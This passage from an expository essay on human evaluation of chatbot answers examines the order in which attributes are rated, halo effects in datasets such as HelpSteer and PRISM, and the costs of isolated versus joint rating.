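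There is a good argument for putting correctness first when raters have to rely on their own judgement, because it is the attribute they are most likely to guess from the prose. A rater who has just entered a 5 for style has been paying attention to the prose instead of the facts, and may also be less willing to start looking up dates. Kahneman and colleagues similarly advise starting their protocol with any make-or-break assessment. For example, a company should ask whether a new technology works before asking what it will cost. When a question asks for a date, the make-or-break assessment is whether the date is correct.

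Rating correctness first can lower the style score. A rater who has just found an error in the canal answer may find its confident tone pompous and take off a point for it. Most evaluators should accept that risk, since a style score that is slightly too low usually does less damage than a false answer that passes as correct. But if raters check claims one by one against a source, they can rate style first, before they know about the error. The correctness score then depends on a list of verdicts and should be hard to sway, much as the conventions score was for the essay graders.

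Shuffling the attributes for each rater would keep one order from affecting every score in the same direction. It wouldn't make any single rater's scores more accurate, and half of the raters would still judge style before correctness. It would be more useful to run a small trial in which raters see the canal answer with the right or the wrong year, in good or clumsy prose, and score either correctness or style first. The better order is the one that reduces both the effect of the prose on correctness scores and the effect of the year on style scores. If each order reduces only one of these effects, the evaluator has to decide which score matters more.

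### Choosing an order for the purpose

An evaluator who wants to know what users like should ask people who have never seen a list of attributes, because users don't fill in a checklist before deciding whether they are happy with an answer. If the same raters must also score attributes, the overall score should come first, even though the evidence that a checklist distorts it is weaker than Hosking and colleagues suggest. The attribute scores are then less trustworthy because the overall score may have influenced them, so using them to explain the overall score may be partly circular.

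Developers should not always reward what users like at first sight. In Hosking and colleagues' experiments, overall scores correlated .68 with other workers' ratings of how assertive the text was. Among workers who never saw the checklist, refusing to answer lowered the overall score most, and factual errors lowered it much less. This may be partly because the crowd workers who marked the errors missed most of them, which would understate the effect of factual errors. But users also can't object to errors they don't notice.

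When the goal is to find faults, raters should score the attributes before giving any overall score. The evaluator may not need an overall score at all, since a 2 for correctness already shows what is wrong with the canal answer. If a project needs both diagnosis and users' preferences, it is safest to have different people give the overall score.

A developer might also want to know what users would prefer if they knew the facts. An overall score given after the rater has checked the claims comes closest to that. The same rater could give an overall score twice, once on first reading and again after the check. A rater who gives the canal answer a 5 and then a 2 has shown how a user might react when trusting the date and after learning that it is wrong. Some raters will stick to their first score to avoid contradicting themselves, so a separate group should give a score only after the check.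 If that group's average is clearly lower than the first group's second average, giving the first score has raised the second.

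## What released datasets did, and what isolation costs

In four well-known public datasets of attribute ratings, the same person scored every attribute of a response. NVIDIA researchers built two of them, *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) and *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), to train reward models. *HelpSteer* contains scores for 37,120 responses. *HelpSteer2* used more raters and stricter checks on 21,362 responses, mostly from stronger models. Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) built *BeaverTails* to separate helpfulness from safety. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* records how 1,500 people judged the replies in their own conversations with language models.

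| Dataset | Raters | What each person scored | Preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | About 200 US contractors, one per response | Helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity | Guidelines with examples, and a course ending in a test on 35 responses |
| HelpSteer2 | About 1,000 US contractors, at least three per response | The same five, for two responses in turn | Similar guidelines and screening |
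| BeaverTails | Over 70 college-educated crowd workers | Two rankings, for helpfulness and harmlessness | Written guidelines, with checks by a quality-control team |
| PRISM | 1,500 crowd workers, each in their own conversations | An overall score for each response, then seven attributes of the favourite | No guidelines on what makes a response good |

In both HelpSteer datasets, helpfulness is an overall score, and the guidelines list it first. A rater who followed that order had already scored the response overall before rating correctness. The HelpSteer2 guidelines offer some protection against halo. One worked example, a reply that blames eczema on a tainted body and soul, gets 3 out of 4 for coherence and 0 for correctness, which shows raters that a clear answer can be entirely wrong. Raters can also tick a box if they couldn't verify key information, so an evaluator can find correctness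 scores that may reflect only how well the response was written.

But correctness in these guidelines also covers completeness. An answer that leaves out something the user asked for loses points on both correctness and helpfulness, so the two scores would correlate even without halo.

The BeaverTails workers first labelled each answer safe or unsafe after considering 14 kinds of harm. They then ranked several answers to the same prompt, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The safety labels were visible throughout, so an "unsafe" label could have lowered an answer's helpfulness rank too. A safeguard limited influence in the other direction. Every safe answer had to rank above every unsafe one for harmlessness, so a clear recipe for methamphetamine couldn't outrank a safe reply there, however helpful a worker found it.

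*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan et al., 2023) used the same method and found that workers agreed 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when they gave one overall preference. Ranking the two qualities separately is probably easier because workers don't have to decide how much danger outweighs a useful answer. But agreement in BeaverTails was only 62.4% and 60.9%, so the gain may depend on the workers or the answers. The comparison also doesn't test the effect of using separate raters, because the same person ranked both qualities.

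PRISM's procedure is the most open to halo. Participants rated up to four replies on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", continued the conversation with the model they liked best, and only then scored the attributes of its first reply. By then they had already chosen that reply as the best and read more of the same model's writing.

### Why the correlations differ

The two HelpSteer datasets used the same five scores, but the correlations with helpfulness changed considerably:

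| Correlation with helpfulness | HelpSteer | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | .85 | .94 |
| Coherence | .63 | .50 |
| Complexity | .24 | .18 |
| Verbosity | .26 | .06 |

In HelpSteer, correctness alone accounts for 72.7% of the variance in helpfulness (the square of the unrounded correlation). All four attributes together account for 73.0%, so coherence adds almost nothing, even though it correlates with helpfulness at .63. This requires the correctness and coherence scores to correlate with each other at about .7 to .8. That seems high, since an answer can easily have one quality without the other, as the canal answer does. But a single model wrote all the responses, and it may well have written less coherently whenever it didn't know the facts.

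Wang and colleagues suggest that correctness matters more in HelpSteer2 because nearly all the responses are coherent; their coherence ratings average 3.64 out of 4. When coherence hardly varies, it can't explain much of the variation in helpfulness. Lower noise is probably another reason. HelpSteer had one rater per response, while HelpSteer2 had several and discarded about half of all annotations. Agreement on correctness, measured by weighted kappa, rose from .47 in the initial annotations to .79 in the final data. Less noise would raise the correlation between correctness and helpfulness even if halo stayed the same.

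The filtering may also have preserved shared halo. Suppose two raters trust the canal answer and give it a 4 for helpfulness, while a third looks up the date and gives it a 1. Under the HelpSteer2 rules, a gap of more than two points brings in two more raters. If they also miss the error, the score from the rater who checked is dropped, because the dataset keeps only the three raters who agree most closely.

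Low correlations in these data don't prove that raters judged carefully either. Complexity and verbosity are neutral descriptions, so a rater who likes an answer has no obvious reason to call it wordier. The weak correlations between these two attributes and helpfulness therefore don't show that the correctness scores are free of halo.

Halo can even make helpfulness and safety scores look more independent. A refusal to explain how to make a weapon is safe but unhelpful, so the true correlation on dangerous prompts may be negative. If the true correlation is −.30 in the earlier model of a score, halo would raise the correlation between one rater's two scores to .10. An evaluator might conclude that the rater had separated the two qualities, when halo had hidden a real conflict between them.

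Correlations from different datasets are hard to compare when they are calculated differently. In *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics*, Sai, Dixit and colleagues (2021) examined human ratings for six tasks, including translation, summarising and dialogue. Most pairs of attributes correlated below .5, and the highest correlation was .76, between how interesting and how enjoyable a dialogue was. These figures are Kendall's tau, which compares the order of scores and is usually lower than the ordinary correlation used in the HelpSteer papers. If scores follow a bell curve, a tau of .5 corresponds to an ordinary correlation of about .71, and .76 to about .93, which is close to the correlation between correctness and helpfulness in HelpSteer2.

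Sai and colleagues conclude that a single score is inadequate for most of these tasks. For translation, however, they cite an ordinary correlation of .69 between fluency and adequacy to justify asking raters for only one score. That inference is risky because halo may have produced part of the correlation. If so, the remedy would be to collect the two scores differently, since a single score would permanently hide the difference between a fluent translation and an accurate one.

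### What people said they wanted and what they rewarded

Before seeing any replies, PRISM participants said how important various attributes were to them. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (October 2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, compared these priorities with 29,347 ratings. When they averaged participants' attribute scores for each of the 21 models, the averages for different attributes correlated at .92 across models. Averaging over many people removes most individual halo, so this correlation must largely reflect shared halo or models that really were better in every way. Participants also scored only their favourites, which can distort the correlation further.

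Even so, the scores for each attribute contained some separate information. People who cared more about an attribute gave higher overall ratings to models that other participants considered strong on it. This link disappeared when the researchers paired how much people cared about one attribute with the models' scores on another. Merging scores that correlate at .92 could therefore still lose a useful difference.

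Longer replies tended to get higher scores for being factual and informative, while the density of names and numbers made hardly any difference. Participants may have mistaken length for substance, or the longer replies may have told them more. Chen and colleagues had no independent check of whether the replies were true, so they couldn't tell which explanation was right.

In PRISM and HelpSteer, only one person scored the attributes of each response. A high correlation between attributes could come entirely from the responses or largely from that person's impression, and no statistical method can tell which without further assumptions. HelpSteer2 had several raters per response, so comparing one rater's correctness score with another's helpfulness score could reveal individual halo, but it couldn't separate shared halo from true correlation. Dušek, Novikova and Rieser (2019), in *Evaluating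 the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation*, released 36,000 restaurant texts with their human ratings from the E2E NLG Challenge. A researcher could add joint ratings, which the challenge did not collect.

### Do separate scores make better reward models?

If joint scores contain too much halo, reward models trained on them should have trouble distinguishing the attributes. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) compared a reward model trained on all five HelpSteer2 scores with one trained on helpfulness alone. On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model gives the better of two responses a higher score, the helpfulness-only model did slightly better, at 93.0 against 92.4. The correctness scores nearly duplicated the helpfulness scores in these data, so they added little information, whether or not halo caused the similarity.

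In the first HelpSteer paper, Wang and colleagues trained a chatbot on the attribute scores, then repeated the training with one attribute left out at a time. Omitting correctness caused the largest drop on a general test of helpfulness, from 7.54 to 6.92, so the correctness scores were useful. But on TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy, omitting correctness lowered the result only from .561 to .547, while omitting coherence, complexity or verbosity lowered it to .538, .537 or .522. If the correctness scores mainly tracked the truth, one would expect omitting them to cause the largest drop on this test too. The differences are small enough that chance variation in training might explain them.

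None of these papers compares reward models trained on jointly collected ratings with models trained on separately collected ones. A researcher could collect both kinds of ratings for the same responses, train one model on each, and test both models on pairs such as the polished canal answer with the wrong year and a clumsy one with the right year. The model trained on separate ratings should give the clumsy answer more points for correctness. Ideally, the researcher would run the comparison twice, once with the same number of raters for each attribute and once with the same budget, because isolation might improve the scores and still be a poor use of money.

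### The price of reading again

Isolated rating is expensive mainly because someone has to read the response again for every attribute. If K is the number of attributes, the time for one set of scores is:

joint time = reading + K × deciding

isolated time = K × (reading + deciding)

Suppose a response takes 60 seconds to read and each score takes 15 seconds to decide. With four attributes, joint rating takes 60 + 4 × 15 = 120 seconds. Isolated rating takes 4 × (60 + 15) = 300 seconds, because the response is read three more times. Using a separate rater pool for each attribute also takes 300 seconds in total, divided among four people.

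The number of judgments needed grows quickly as attributes are added. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used 21 language models to compare 50,013 pairs of responses on 87 attributes, one attribute at a time and in both orders, which took 182.7 million calls. Its human study had seven raters and covered 55 comparisons.

Isolated scores may be more reliable, so an evaluator may need fewer raters. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of an average over n raters, where r is the reliability of one:

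reliability of the average = n × r ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

For scores on the development of ideas in school essays, Lai and colleagues found single-rater reliabilities of .50 with separate raters and .43 with joint raters. To reach .80 with these figures:

| | Isolated rating | Joint rating |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability of one rater | .50 | .43 |
| Raters needed per attribute | 4 | 6 |
| Time for one set of four scores | 300 seconds | 120 seconds |
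| Total time per response | 1,200 seconds | 720 seconds |

Joint rating costs much less than isolated rating, even though it needs two more raters. With five joint raters, reliability is already .79, at half the cost of isolated rating. At the £9 an hour that PRISM paid, joint rating costs £1.80 per response and isolated rating costs £3.00. For a dataset the size of HelpSteer2, that is about £38,000 or £64,000, before any checking or discarded work.

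The calculation assumes that all four attributes have the same reliabilities, that different raters' errors are unrelated, and that every reading takes equally long. It also treats reliability as the goal, although shared halo raises reliability too.

Adding joint raters substantially reduces individual halo. In the earlier model, individual halo contributes 0.3 to the covariance of one rater's scores for two attributes. With six joint raters, that contribution falls to 0.05, while shared halo still contributes 0.2. Giving each attribute its own raters would remove the 0.05 but leave the 0.2, so with six raters, separate pools would not remove most of the remaining halo.

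### When isolation is cheaper

Isolated rating takes less rater time than joint rating when responses are short. With four isolated raters, six joint raters and 15 seconds per decision, it saves time if reading a response takes less than 12 seconds. A restaurant description that takes 10 seconds to read would need 400 seconds of isolated rating or 420 of joint rating. Isolated rating also saves time when decisions are long enough. If reading takes 60 seconds, each decision must take more than 75.

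Isolation also takes less rater time if people who rate one attribute can skim. At 15 seconds per decision, they would have to read each response in under 30 seconds on average. Someone rating all four attributes in turn could reach that average by spending 60 seconds on the first reading and less than 20 on each later one. But the later readings would be faster because the rater remembered the response, and they would also remember the impression that isolation is meant to keep out.

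Isolation can save the most rating time when joint scores are very unreliable. In the RankME experiment, the reliability of quality scores rose from .10 in the joint task to .68 in isolation, and that of naturalness scores from .11 to .42. If those figures describe the reliability of a single worker's scores, reaching .80 on quality would take 36 raters in the joint task but only two in isolation. In isolation, naturalness would need six raters and informativeness one. At 10 seconds to read a response and 15 to decide on each attribute, the nine isolated ratings would take 225 seconds, compared with 1,980 for 36 people rating all three attributes jointly.

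Part of that saving comes from the evaluator being able to buy six ratings of naturalness and only one of informativeness, whereas every joint rater has to score every attribute. But isolation in that experiment may have narrowed what workers meant by quality, and the gain in reliability was much smaller in the essay study. An evaluator should run a pilot to measure the reliability of both isolated and joint ratings before assuming that isolation will be worth its cost.

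### What raters actually earned

Hosking and colleagues paid crowd workers £0.30 per pair of responses for overall scores alone, and £0.60 per pair for overall scores plus ten error checks on each response. If the payments matched the time needed, reading a response cost about 13.5p and each judgement about 1.5p. Collecting all eleven judgements separately would then have cost £1.65 per response instead of 30p.

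These prices probably understate the cost of proper fact-checking. Median pay was over £13 an hour, so the typical worker spent less than 83 seconds reading each response, looking for ten kinds of error and searching for facts. Jain and colleagues' crowd workers needed longer than that to check a single sentence, and joint rating can look cheap because raters skip this checking.

Hosking and colleagues also show that an evaluator can mix protocols. They had different people give the overall scores, the error verdicts and the style ratings, but each error checker looked for all ten errors. This kept opinions about assertiveness out of the factuality verdicts, and they didn't have to pay a separate reader for each kind of error.

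### Isolating only correctness

Correctness is probably the most useful attribute to isolate for chatbot answers, since raters who don't check the facts are likely to guess it from the prose. If one person rates the other three attributes together in 105 seconds and another spends 75 seconds on correctness, one set of scores takes 180 seconds, compared with 120 for rating all four together and 300 for rating each separately. With the essay reliabilities, reaching .80 on every attribute would take six joint raters and four correctness raters, or 930 seconds in total.

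The extra time matters even less when raters have to search for sources to check the facts. Suppose this raises the time for rating correctness from 15 seconds to 150. Joint rating then takes 255 seconds and isolating correctness takes 315, about a quarter more. The extra minute goes to one more reading, since the checking is necessary either way. Isolating correctness also lets specialists rate it without spending time on style.

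This arrangement doesn't prevent halo among the other three scores. A rater who loves the prose of the canal answer may still overrate its relevance. That is usually tolerable if the evaluator mainly wants to catch false answers.

### Isolating a sample

Another option is to have raters score all the attributes jointly, then have separate raters score one attribute each on a random sample of the responses. With at least two joint raters per response, the evaluator can already estimate individual halo by pairing different people's scores. The sample is still worth paying for because it shows whether people judge an attribute differently when it's the only one they score. If the sample contains planted errors, it also shows whether they judge more accurately.

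A few dozen responses won't be enough. With 50 responses, a correlation of .25 typically varies by about .13 by chance, nearly as much as the gap between .25 and .40 in the earlier example. With 500, it varies by about .04. If six joint raters score each of 5,000 responses, the main collection would take 1,000 hours. Adding two isolated raters per attribute for 500 of those responses would take about 83 more hours, or 8%.

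The result applies to the dataset as a whole. A researcher can learn from it that the correlation between correctness and style is probably too high, but not whether this canal answer got an undeserved 5. If the sample shows that correctness scores are badly inflated, the evaluator will have to collect them again. The evaluator also needs to repeat the estimate when new models or different kinds of prompts are added, since raters' halo changes with the material.

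Language models could do the isolated ratings more cheaply. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, analysed 3,334 papers on text generation and found that 46% of those from 2025 used language models as judges, while 43% used human evaluation. Only 16% of the 2025 papers checked the model judges against people. The judges' scores tracked human scores for general quality, but did so poorly for the narrower attributes that isolation is meant to measure, such as fluency. Before using model judges for isolated ratings, an evaluator would need to test them against a sample of isolated human ratings.
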